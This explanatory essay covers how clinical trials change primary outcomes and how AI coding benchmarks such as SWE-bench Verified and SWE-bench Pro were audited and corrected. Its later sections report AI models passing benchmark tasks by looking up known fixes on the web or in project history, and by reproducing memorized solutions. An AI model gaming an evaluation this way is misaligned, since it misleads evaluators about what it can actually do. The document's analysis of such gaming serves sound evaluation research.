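Evans (2007) argued in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed after Initiation* that a change of endpoint may be credible if the decision is independent of the data the trial has collected so far. Three questions help to establish whether it is.

1. Where did the new information come from? Results from another trial are a good reason for a change, but a trend in the trial's own data is not.
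2. Has anyone reviewed interim data on the outcome, or on anything related to it?
3. Who made the decision, and what did they know?

Evans considers the third question the most important, and it rules out many of the obvious people to pick a new outcome. Large trials usually have a data monitoring committee, which reviews the results as they come in so that it can stop the trial if patients are being harmed. Its members are a poor choice because they know the most about the data. Investigators may be unsuitable too, even if nobody has run a formal analysis, because a doctor may have noticed that certain patients are doing well, especially in unblinded trials, where people know who is getting which treatment. Evans suggests that trial leaders ask an outside committee that has seen none of the data.

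A trial comparing two lipid-lowering treatments after coronary bypass surgery passed this test even though it began without a primary outcome. The researchers planned to image each patient's arteries at the start and again five years later, and they defined the outcome during the wait. Evans doesn't generally recommend this, but the follow-up data could not have influenced the choice because they did not exist yet.

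A leukemia trial failed on the first two questions. In *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* (2008), Tharmanathan, Calvert and colleagues searched 1,772 trial reports in eight leading journals and found two in which researchers had changed the primary outcome after an interim analysis. One was the leukemia trial, which compared fludarabine with chlorambucil. Its researchers replaced the rate of complete remission with the time patients survived without their disease progressing because, they said, the interim response rate was significantly lower on chlorambucil. Tharmanathan and colleagues compare this kind of change to moving a bet to the winning horse partway through a race. The original outcome was also significant in the end, so the researchers might have done as well without the change.

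Even an independent change can distort a trial. If doctors and patients hear that the primary outcome has changed, they may guess that the treatment isn't working and drop out. Evans calls this operational bias.

### How pooled data can give away the answer

Trialists who change an outcome often say that they saw only pooled data, meaning the number of events across all patients without a breakdown by treatment. This is much safer than seeing the groups separately, but it can still reveal something. If the two groups are the same size, c is the event rate in the control group and t is the rate in the treated group, the pooled rate r is their average, so

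t = 2r − c

Anyone with a good estimate of c can therefore work out t. Suppose earlier studies suggest that 20% of untreated patients will die, and the pooled death rate is 15%. If the 20% rate holds in this trial, only 10% of the treated patients are dying and the drug halves the risk. But the trial may instead have recruited healthier patients than the earlier studies, and the pooled rate is consistent with both explanations.

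A very high or low pooled rate limits how much the groups can differ, even without an estimate of c. Evans gives the example of a trial in which nearly everyone responds to treatment. If the pooled response rate is 95%, neither group's rate can be below 90%, so the two rates can't differ by more than ten points. A trialist who knew this might look for an outcome with more room for a difference.

The control group's event rate reveals more than the pooled rate because it is one side of the comparison, and anyone who knows both rates can calculate the treated group's rate. *Association of Lifestyle Intervention With Risk for Cardiovascular Events* describes a trial of lifestyle changes for people with diabetes in which the monitoring board reported after two years that the control group was having fewer cardiovascular events than expected. The trial then added hospital admissions for angina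 (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) to its primary outcome. Tharmanathan and colleagues accept that a steering committee, which runs the trial, may enlarge the trial based on the pooled event rate, but they consider the same decision biased if it is based on the control group's rate.

Some committees see each group's data separately under neutral labels such as A and B, but side effects can reveal which group is receiving the drug. In a trial of low-dose dopamine for kidney injury, the drug was suspected of causing problems that would rarely occur on a placebo, so a committee that saw them in one group could guess that it was receiving dopamine.

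### CAPRICORN and the cost of a split

CAPRICORN tested carvedilol, a beta-blocker, in 1,959 patients whose hearts were pumping poorly after a heart attack. The original primary outcome was death from any cause. During the trial, the monitoring board noted in a masked analysis that fewer patients were dying than predicted, so the trial could not reach its planned statistical power. The steering committee then added a second primary outcome, death or hospital admission for cardiovascular problems, which would produce more events. The original plan had listed this as the first secondary outcome.

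Testing both outcomes at the usual 5% level would have raised the false positive rate, so the committee split the 5% between them, giving 4.5% to the new composite outcome and 0.5% to deaths alone. The results appeared in *Effect of carvedilol on outcome after myocardial infarction* (2001). The hazard ratio in the table compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, and a value below 1 favors carvedilol.

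| Outcome | Carvedilol | Placebo | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or cardiovascular admission | 340 (35%) | 367 (37%) | 0.92 (0.80 to 1.07) | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Death from any cause | 116 (12%) | 151 (15%) | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.98) | 0.03 | 0.005 |

The trial missed both thresholds and was officially neutral. If the committee had kept deaths as the only primary outcome, the same data would have given a positive result, because the p-value for deaths was 0.03, below the threshold of 0.05. Splitting the 0.05 evenly between the two outcomes would still have given a neutral result, since each threshold would have been 0.025. This comparison slightly favors the original plan, though, because the trialists followed patients until enough primary outcomes had occurred. A trial that counted only deaths might have run longer and ended with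 a different p-value.

The composite outcome failed because hospital admissions obscured the difference in deaths. There were 35 fewer deaths on carvedilol than on placebo, but subtracting the deaths from the composite leaves similar numbers of survivors who went into hospital, 224 on carvedilol and 216 on placebo. Coats (2001), in *CAPRICORN*, attributed the failure to the large number of unspecific admissions for chest pain, and called the threshold for deaths "punitive and unachievable".

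Tharmanathan and colleagues think the change looks like an attempt to get a positive result, and they doubt that monitoring boards are always as blind as trial reports suggest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reprints the trialists' account as an example of good reporting. Both views can be right, because clear reporting doesn't show that a decision was independent. On Evans's questions, the information came from inside the trial and a board had reviewed the data, but the people who decided were apparently told only about overall mortality. If they had known that carvedilol was preventing deaths and wanted to exploit that, they would probably have given deaths more than a tenth of the allowance.

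The FDA approved carvedilol for these patients in March 2003, after an advisory panel met on January 7, although Coats had expected American and European regulators to refuse. According to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *GSK Coreg adds mortality claim*, the panel voted that other carvedilol studies and experience with other beta-blockers supported the new use. The FDA had been stricter with aspirin. Evans describes a trial whose primary outcome was death, in which aspirin seemed to prevent heart attacks but was unlikely to reduce deaths. The FDA did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks because that had not been the primary outcome.

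The carvedilol decision was defensible, since a regulator has to consider all the evidence about a drug and not only whether one trial met its target. The description of the trial is harder to defend. The drug's FDA label gives the 23% reduction in deaths and the p-value of 0.03, but not the threshold that the result missed, so a doctor who reads only the label would take the result for an ordinary success. A review, Colucci (2004), also called the reduction "significant", though it made clear that the trialists had revised the primary outcome.

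### ISCHEMIA and a clause written in advance

The ISCHEMIA trial, funded with $84 million from the US National Institutes of Health, compared two treatments for stable heart disease. Patients were assigned either drugs alone or drugs plus an early invasive procedure, usually a stent to open a blocked artery. Recruitment began in 2012 and reached 5,179 patients. In January 2018, 11 months before the trial was due to finish, the primary outcome listed in its public registry entry changed. It had been cardiovascular death or a heart attack, and it now also included resuscitated cardiac arrest and hospital admission for unstable angina or heart failure.

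*Stent trial researchers are accused of changing endpoints to suit results* (Wise, 2018) reported that there had been no public announcement of the change. *Moving the goalposts into unblinded territory* (Rajkumar, Nijjer and colleagues, 2018) argued that the primary outcome is fixed once the first patient joins. Gregg Stone, one of the trial's leaders, told the medical news site the limbic that the approved protocol had provided for the switch if too few events occurred.

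The records support Stone on the main point. The review *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints* traces the five-part outcome back to the original grant application. The steering committee later narrowed it to two parts and planned to switch back if events were scarce. But *Downstream Change of the Primary Endpoint in the ISCHEMIA Trial* (Correia and Rassi, 2018) describes a looser clause in the 2012 protocol, which let an independent panel either extend the follow-up or change the outcome. The clause specified a trigger in advance but left the panel some choice over the response. Outsiders also could not check the clause when the change was made, because the full 2012 protocol appeared in the registry only a month later, in February 2018.

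Correia and Rassi object that a decision based on the pooled event rate depends on the trial's own data and allows a reasonable prediction of the main result. The claim about prediction seems too strong. The trialists had planned for event rates of 20% with drugs alone and 16.4% with the procedure, or 18.2% pooled. A lower pooled rate could mean that the procedure worked better than expected, or that both groups were healthier than expected.

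Their other objections would apply even if the decision had been independent. Deaths and heart attacks are fairly unambiguous, but admission for chest pain depends on a doctor's judgment. Doctors in ISCHEMIA knew who had been treated invasively and might have been quicker to admit patients who had not, which would have made the procedure look better than it was. Correia and Rassi also argue that the low event rate was an important finding. If these patients rarely die or have heart attacks, an invasive procedure has little to prevent, and a benefit that can only be detected with extra power may be too small to matter. They point out that a longer follow-up would have kept the original question.

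The trialists argued that unstable angina should be included because admissions for it matter to patients and cost money, and the procedure might prevent them. They used a strict definition, and there were relatively few such admissions.

In November 2019 the trialists reported that the procedure had not reduced events under the five-part outcome, according to *the landmark ischemia study*, an account by a doctor who was in the audience. Cardiovascular deaths and heart attacks, the components of the original outcome, did not differ between the groups either, so the redefinition did not change the conclusion. The bias that the critics feared would have favored the procedure, which makes its failure to show a benefit more convincing. Nobody could have known these results in January 2018, so they don't settle whether the change was wise.

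The time of measurement, another part of the metric, may have mattered more. *Effects of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention on Death and Myocardial Infarction*, a meta-analysis that included the trial, notes that the procedure caused some heart attacks at the start and prevented others later. The two groups' curves crossed at about two years, so the apparent effect on heart attacks depends on when one measures it.

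### PACE and the definition of recovery

PACE was a British trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, and the dispute over it concerns a secondary outcome, recovery. Under the protocol, patients had to score at least 85 out of 100 on a physical function questionnaire and meet other criteria to count as recovered. When White and colleagues published the recovery results in 2013, they had lowered the required score to 60 and relaxed some of the other criteria. Wilshire and colleagues (2017) applied the protocol's definition to the trial's data.

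| Treatment | Recovered, published definition | Recovered, protocol definition |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioral therapy | 22% | 7% |
| Graded exercise therapy | 22% | 4% |
| Specialist medical care alone | 7% | 3% |

Each therapy roughly tripled the recovery rate under the published definition, but under the protocol's definition the rates were low and neither therapy was significantly better than medical care alone.

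White and colleagues argued that a threshold of 85 was too strict, because about half of the working-age population would fall below it. They also said they had made the changes before analyzing recovery. Wilshire and colleagues replied that the new definition was too lax. Patients could enter the trial with a score of 65, so someone could worsen to 60 and still meet the physical function criterion for recovery.

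The trialists' reason for the change came from outside the trial, which favors them on Evans's first question. The third question is harder for them, because they chose the new definition themselves, in an unblinded trial, and had published its main results on fatigue and physical function in 2011. Setting a definition before the recovery analysis offers limited protection if the people setting it already know how the groups scored on its components.

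But the overlap with the entry criterion would be a fault even if the investigators had known nothing. A definition of recovery should exclude people who are as ill as the trial required them to be at the start. White and colleagues may well have been right that 85 was too high, but that doesn't justify lowering it to 60. Publishing the recovery rates under both definitions in 2013 would have shown readers how much of the benefit depended on the change.

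### ACTT-1 and a correction for outside evidence

ACTT-1, which tested the antiviral drug remdesivir in 1,062 hospital patients with COVID-19, is a much cleaner case. It began in February 2020, when doctors knew little about how the disease progressed. The primary outcome was originally each patient's condition on day 15, on an eight-point scale from being at home without limitations to death. In early April, after data from elsewhere suggested that the illness could last longer than expected, the researchers changed the primary outcome to time to recovery, measured up to day 29. They kept the day-15 score as a key secondary outcome.

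The monitoring board reviewed the efficacy data only after this change. According to the trial's main report (Beigel et al., 2020), the statisticians who proposed the change did not know which patients had received remdesivir and had seen no outcome data. The change therefore does well on all three of Evans's questions. Patients on remdesivir recovered significantly faster.

But independence does not solve every statistical problem. *Group‐Sequential Designs With an Externally‐Driven Change of Primary Endpoint* (Yarahmadi, Dodd and colleagues, 2025) considers trials in which a committee checks the results several times and stops early if the treatment is clearly working. Suppose the committee has been checking outcome A, and outside evidence then leads the trialists to switch to outcome B, on which they have also been collecting data. The checks on A can still bias the test of B, because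 patients who happen to be doing well on day 15 also tend to recover sooner. If chance good results on A stop the trial early, they will often make the treatment look better on B too.

Ignoring the earlier checks on A would therefore produce too many false positives if A and B are correlated. Treating them as if they had been checks on B could make the test too strict. Yarahmadi and colleagues estimate the correlation between the test results for A and B, then calculate a threshold for B that keeps the false positive rate within its limit however well the treatment works on A.

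They illustrate this with simulated data based on ACTT-1. The trial stops at the third of five planned checks, with 1,106 patients, because A passed its threshold of 2.41 standard errors. The trialists then switch to B. Its result of about 2.24 standard errors passes the method's threshold for B, 2.09, but would have failed the threshold used for A. The threshold for a single test with no earlier checks would have been 1.96.

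The method assumes that outside evidence prompted the switch, which no calculation can confirm. It also requires data on B from patients already in the trial. If trialists got the idea for the new outcome from their own data, Evans proposes treating the trial so far as exploratory and testing the new outcome only on data collected afterwards. This is practical only in very large, long trials.

### How often outcomes change without notice

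The trials above attracted attention because people could see that the outcome had changed, but often they can't see this. Evans cites two studies in which Chan and colleagues compared trial protocols with the published articles. In 62% of 102 Danish trials, at least one primary outcome had been changed, introduced or omitted, and primary outcomes differed in 40% of 48 Canadian trials. According to Hopewell and colleagues, none of these 150 articles mentioned the changes.

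Those trials were approved or funded in the 1990s, before registration became common. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked whether reporting had improved. It covered all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, and compared the outcomes in each article with those specified before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a trial-reporting standard that requires authors to declare changes to outcomes. The researchers therefore counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed the change.

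- Articles on 58 of the trials (87%) had discrepancies that needed a correction letter.
- Authors reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly, and 55% of the planned secondary ones.
- They added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying that these were new.
- They declared only 13.7% of all the new outcomes.

The researchers sent a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. COMPare's leaders also added two outcomes to their own study after planning it and said so in the article.

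Some of these numbers depend on how one counts. In the companion paper on researchers' replies, Goldacre and colleagues describe a trial that measured depression and anxiety at several points over two years. They counted 21 undeclared outcomes because nobody had specified those time points in advance. The trialists objected that repeated measurements of one thing are not separate outcomes. A less strict count would lower the average of 5.4. It would matter less for the primary outcomes, because about a fifth of the trials left at least one primary outcome out of the article. The study doesn't show how many changes were made to improve a result. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found that changes to outcomes favored significant results in half of the trials where researchers had checked.

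Other trialists replied that they had finalized their outcomes before anyone unblinded the data. If true, this is a good answer to Evans's worry about bias, but it doesn't excuse leaving the change out of the article. Readers who don't know that an outcome changed can't ask who decided to change it or what those people knew at the time.

Item 10 of the 2025 CONSORT checklist covers important changes made after a trial starts, including any outcome or analysis that was not planned, together with the reason. Hopewell and colleagues add that authors should report when each change happened, because a change made after unblinding carries a different risk. Under item 14, authors should specify each planned outcome in detail, including the measurement, the method of aggregation and the time point, which closes a loophole Evans had described. If a protocol names only "CD4 count", a measure of immune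 cells, the outcome could be the count at week 24, the change since the start, or whether the count doubled, and trialists could pick the most favorable version without appearing to change anything.

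## Correcting a faulty benchmark

A benchmark may need correcting simply because its tests mark some answers incorrectly. SWE-bench, the coding benchmark in several examples above, has had this problem more than once. OpenAI helped produce a corrected version in 2024, abandoned it for SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, and withdrew its support for that replacement in July.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a bug report or feature request that the developers of an open-source project have already resolved. The model receives the report or request and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch without seeing the tests that will grade it. The developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject a correct patch that differs from that fix or accept a wrong one the developers didn't anticipate.

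### The first correction

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers labeled each task, and OpenAI removed the 68.3% of tasks in which at least one of them reported a serious fault. OpenAI took 500 of the remaining tasks, about 540, and released them that August as SWE-bench Verified. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified.

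The new set had fewer long tasks, which could explain part of the rise. OpenAI therefore compared tasks of similar difficulty and found that success rates still rose, most clearly among the easier ones. This supports OpenAI's view that it had mainly removed unfair tasks rather than hard ones.

But GPT-4o must have passed about 8% of the tasks OpenAI removed. The sound tasks made up 31.7% of the original benchmark, so a success rate of 33.2% on them accounts for only 10.5 of the original 16 points. The other 5.5 points came from the removed tasks. Some of those passes were probably fair, since one reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task. Others may have been wrong patches that weak tests failed to catch.

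The reviewers had little reason to look for weak tests. They rated how vague each description was and whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they could report tests that were too easy to pass only in a free-text box for other problems. OpenAI had some reason for this emphasis, because it used SWE-bench to watch for risky levels of autonomy, and for that purpose underrating a model is more dangerous than overrating it.

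### Equal scrutiny of failures and successes

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and passes 60. Ten of its 40 failures are correct patches that the tests rejected, and 12 of its 60 passes are wrong patches that the tests accepted. The model solved 60 + 10 − 12 = 58 tasks. An auditor who finds these errors can regrade the patches or drop the faulty tasks.

| Answers the auditor checks | Score after re-marking | Score after dropping faulty tasks |
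|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| Failures only | 70% | 60 out of 90, or 66.7% |
| Successes only | 48% | 48 out of 88, or 54.5% |
| Both | 58% | 48 out of 78, or 61.5% |

An auditor who checks only the failures will find tests that reject good answers but miss tests that accept bad ones. Re-marking a failure as correct adds a success, and dropping it shrinks the denominator, so the score can only rise. Even if every correction is right, the new score can be further from the truth than the old one. Checking only the successes has the opposite effect. Equal scrutiny means checking successes and failures by the same standard, ideally without knowing which answers passed.

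Dropping tasks that one model failed cannot lower that model's score, but it can lower the scores of other models. If a rival also scored 60% but had passed eight of the ten dropped tasks, its score would fall to 52 out of 90, or 57.8%. Auditing only one model's failures therefore tends to favor that model over its competitors.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% (measured by OpenAI on 477 of the 500 tasks) to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by the benchmark, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they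 reported.

They judged 59.4% of these tasks faulty. In 35.5%, the tests required a detail of the solution that the model had no way to know. One task called for a program to read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct patch that gave the function another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

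The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks in this audit. Even this minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had once estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI audited only the tests for tasks that o3, one of its own models, often failed. Tests that are too easy to pass would mostly belong to the 362 tasks it didn't audit. Scores corrected using this audit would therefore have been biased upwards, and o3 would have been the most likely to benefit. OpenAI withdrew the benchmark instead, partly because it had separate reasons to distrust the successes.

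### What other researchers found among the successes

*UTBoost* (2025) added new tests to SWE-bench Verified, repaired the software that reads the test results, and found 169 wrong patches that had passed. Correcting these results changed 11 of the 45 leaderboard positions. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also found wrong patches that had passed all the developers' tests.

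Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found many more. They had an AI model write tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and further tests to catch them. The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading systems, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and its rank fell from first to fifth.

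Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 where the new tests favored the original developers' solution, and corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Leaving the 53 tasks out of the revision gave 15.2%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had passed, so their revision could only lower scores. Suppose the top system had failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty, but all 82 of its patches were correct. Counting those patches as passes would raise its score from 62.2% to 78.6%, almost exactly its score before the revision. The assumption is generous, but it shows that wrongly failed patches could be as common as wrongly passed ones.

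In METR (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged. After adjusting for this, METR found that they would have merged about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 points lower by this standard. But the maintainers also rejected patches for poor style, so part of the gap comes from a change in what was measured, from fixing the bug to writing code that a project would accept.

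METR also had the maintainers review a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one task. This is consistent with OpenAI's 59.4%. OpenAI had picked tasks that a model often failed and checked whether their tests would reject a valid patch. METR checked whether the tests had actually rejected a valid patch, and many patches that fail an unfair test are wrong anyway. A sample of 27 tasks is also too small to rule out a rate several times higher.

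### Contamination as a reason to retire a test

A benchmark is contaminated if models have seen its tasks or solutions in training. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples from each model but did not say how many tasks were affected.

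GPT-5.2 raised suspicion by solving 31 tasks that had been considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter in training from a later version of the software.

Contamination makes unfair tests worse. If a test requires a detail the task doesn't state, a model that has memorized the original fix will pass, while a model that works out its own correct fix may fail. This advantage matters most near the top of the scale. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%. A lead of a point or two could easily come from memorized fixes.

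Better tests can expose a wrong patch, but they can't show whether the model remembered a fix or worked it out. An evaluator could drop the remembered tasks, but each model may remember different ones, and a model that doesn't recite a fix when prompted may still have seen it. It was therefore reasonable for OpenAI to retire the benchmark. OpenAI also claimed less than it would have by correcting the scores, because it did not present new scores as measuring the same thing.

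### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, because OpenAI's checks had found less contamination in it. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI audited Pro's tests only after making the recommendation, which it retracted on July 8, 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

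An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment on each. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. Based on the results, OpenAI said about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed in depth | Judged faulty | Share of those reviewed | Share of the benchmark |
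|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | At least 16.4% of 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | At least 27.4% of 731 |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | At least 34.1% of 731 |

These minimums depend on the reviewers having been right about the tasks they judged faulty. In the Pro audit, the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged, and they could read its analysis after forming a first opinion. Both may have made them more likely to find faults.

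The Pro audit came closer to equal scrutiny because OpenAI asked whether successes were valid as well as whether failures were fair. One of its four categories was tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. But nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks more deeply, so the audit can't show how many weak tests the filter missed. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

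Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, checked both failures and successes. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 Pro tasks at random, had ten model configurations try each one three times, and asked an AI judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The effect on scores depends on what these percentages are shares of. If they are shares of all runs, fixing every error would raise the average score by 15.5 points. If they are shares of the wrong patches and of the correct patches, and half of all patches were correct, the average score would be about 42%, or 8 points too low.

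### How models passed broken tasks

The best reported score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound. Even a model that passed every sound task would need another

80.3 − 72.6 = 7.7 points

from broken ones, which is about 56 of the 200. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4 points. The true figures are probably higher, since a model is unlikely to pass every sound task. If it passed 90% of them, it must also have passed more than half of the 200 broken ones. Developers kept reporting Pro scores after the retraction, and in September 2026 Morph listed one of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, which would include at least 17.3 points from broken tasks.

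Tests that checked too little can explain only part of the 7.7 points. The agents judged them the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark, so at least 3.6 points came from tasks with a different main fault. By the engineers' figures, it was at least 5 points. On those tasks, a model had to satisfy tests that were too strict or didn't match the description.

The model may sometimes have guessed an unstated detail correctly because it was the obvious choice or followed the project's conventions. Such a task is unfair but still solvable. The model may also have memorized the fix. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 included a footnote about evidence of memorization on Pro. The reviewers may also have judged some sound tasks to be faulty.

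Another possibility is that the model looked up the answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an investigation by Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read all 731 of Claude Opus 4.8's runs on Pro without knowing which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's stored history, which still contained later changes.

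Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. By the calculation above, broken tasks contributed at least 14.5 points to the first score and at least 0.4 points to the second. One would expect this drop if the model had passed broken tasks by finding the original fixes, although Jain doesn't give separate scores for those tasks.

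The rerun was also a better correction than rescoring the old runs. Counting every retrieved fix as a failure would have cut the score to about 32%. In the rerun, the model scored 73% without access to the fixes, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer, unless it remembered the fixes from training.

### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI had a commercial interest in Pro's decline. In Wombatech's list of published scores, the 80.3% belongs to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the retraction came the same week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that, in an index by the analytics firm Artificial Analysis, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests. When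 the firm replaced Pro with DeepSWE, Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

But Artificial Analysis made that change in mid-June, weeks before OpenAI's retraction, because models had been copying fixes from the projects' histories. Yu and colleagues had found weak tests in Pro in March. OpenAI also had to admit that its advice had been wrong, and its February audit had exposed contamination in its own models. The case for abandoning Pro therefore doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI.

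In 2024 OpenAI released its reviewers' labels for every task they had examined, but Ganhotra notes that in 2026 OpenAI published its findings, including the figure of 30%, without the verdicts on individual tasks. With those verdicts, Scale AI could dispute particular cases, and anyone with a model's results could recalculate its score on the sound tasks or check whether Fable 5 had passed 56 of the broken tasks or 150. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard include such an audit trail, with a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark.

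### A correction that hurt the auditor's own model

Cursor had a similar conflict of interest, but its correction counted against its own model, Composer 2.5. On Pro, Composer fell by 20.7 points under the stricter conditions, the largest drop in the study. Cursor also reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, with the same restrictions. All 18 model configurations that Jain lists scored lower, and many changed rank.

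| Model and effort setting | Standard conditions | Strict conditions | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1st to 1st |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8th to 14th |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9th to 18th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15th to 8th |

The larger score drops among newer models after internet access was cut off more likely came from losing access to the fixes than from losing ordinary documentation. Opus 4.6's score barely fell under the same restrictions, which suggests that the restrictions alone did not make the tasks much harder.

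The tasks and tests stayed the same, but the score now measures what an agent can do without the web and the project's history, rather than with them. Jain accepts that some evaluations should allow both, since programmers use them at work. The strict score is the better measure for a claim about fixing bugs that nobody has fixed before, because no one will have published the answer.

Cursor had something to gain from discrediting public benchmarks. Jain recommends tests built from private code, such as the company's own CursorBench. Private code keeps the answers off the web, but Ganhotra objects that nobody outside the company can check the scores.

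## Comparing results across versions of a test

When Cursor tightened the conditions on SWE-bench Multilingual, it had results for all 18 model configurations under both the old and new conditions, so readers could compare any two models under the same conditions. Evaluators often can't afford to repeat every run after a change. If they test only new models on the new version, a higher score may come from a better model, an easier test, or both.

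### Freezing and backfilling

The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains two remedies with an invented example. An evaluator tests GPT-4o on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, then updates the software and tests GPT-5. The update raises the time limit for each task to six minutes, which could improve any model's score.

The evaluator can freeze the test by reinstalling the old version and running GPT-5 on it, or backfill by running GPT-4o on the new version.

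| | Old version | New version, longer time limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Comparing GPT-4o on the old version with GPT-5 on the new one gives GPT-5 a lead of 4.6 points. The lead shrinks to 3.1 points if the evaluator freezes the test and 3.5 if they backfill, so the time limit accounts for about a quarter to a third of the apparent lead. The standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points, so even the remaining lead could be noise.

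The example comes from the manual for Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on Inspect. Each test's version has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could affect results, such as new scoring rules, tasks, prompts or time limits. The letter changes when users have to run the test differently, for example because a setting has a new name. Results from 3-A and 3-B are comparable, but the update in the example went from 3-A to 4-B, so the evaluator has to rerun the test before comparing the models.

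Readers can tell from the version number that results may differ, but not by how much or why, so each test also has a changelog. The entry for 4-B lists the longer time limit and new settings for processors and memory. The entry for 3-A records a "bugfix" that skips a competition because it is no longer available. Skipping it changes the denominator, so a reader couldn't tell from the "bugfix" label alone whether old scores still apply.

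Freezing keeps any faults the old version has, and the test may become too easy for new models. Backfilling avoids both problems, but it can be expensive and is impossible if the old model is no longer available.

### Linking two versions

An evaluator who can rerun only some of the old models can use them to link the two versions. For each model in this overlap, divide the new score by the old one. The average of these ratios is the link factor, L, and the estimated new score of a model outside the overlap is

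L × old score

If every model tested on both versions scored 20% higher on the new one, a model that scored 50 on the old version would get a linked score of 60.

This assumes that the ratio would be the same for models outside the overlap as for those inside it. Evaluators can't check this directly, but they can check whether the ratios within the overlap are similar. If they differ widely, it is safer to leave the old scores as they are and report both versions side by side.

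### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original test, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, which increased the total from 170 to 228. Of the 53 tasks it altered, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long people take, and 13 got both. Only 102 of the 228 tasks were the same as before. METR generally removed or altered tasks because the description was confusing, models could easily cheat, or the scoring code had errors.

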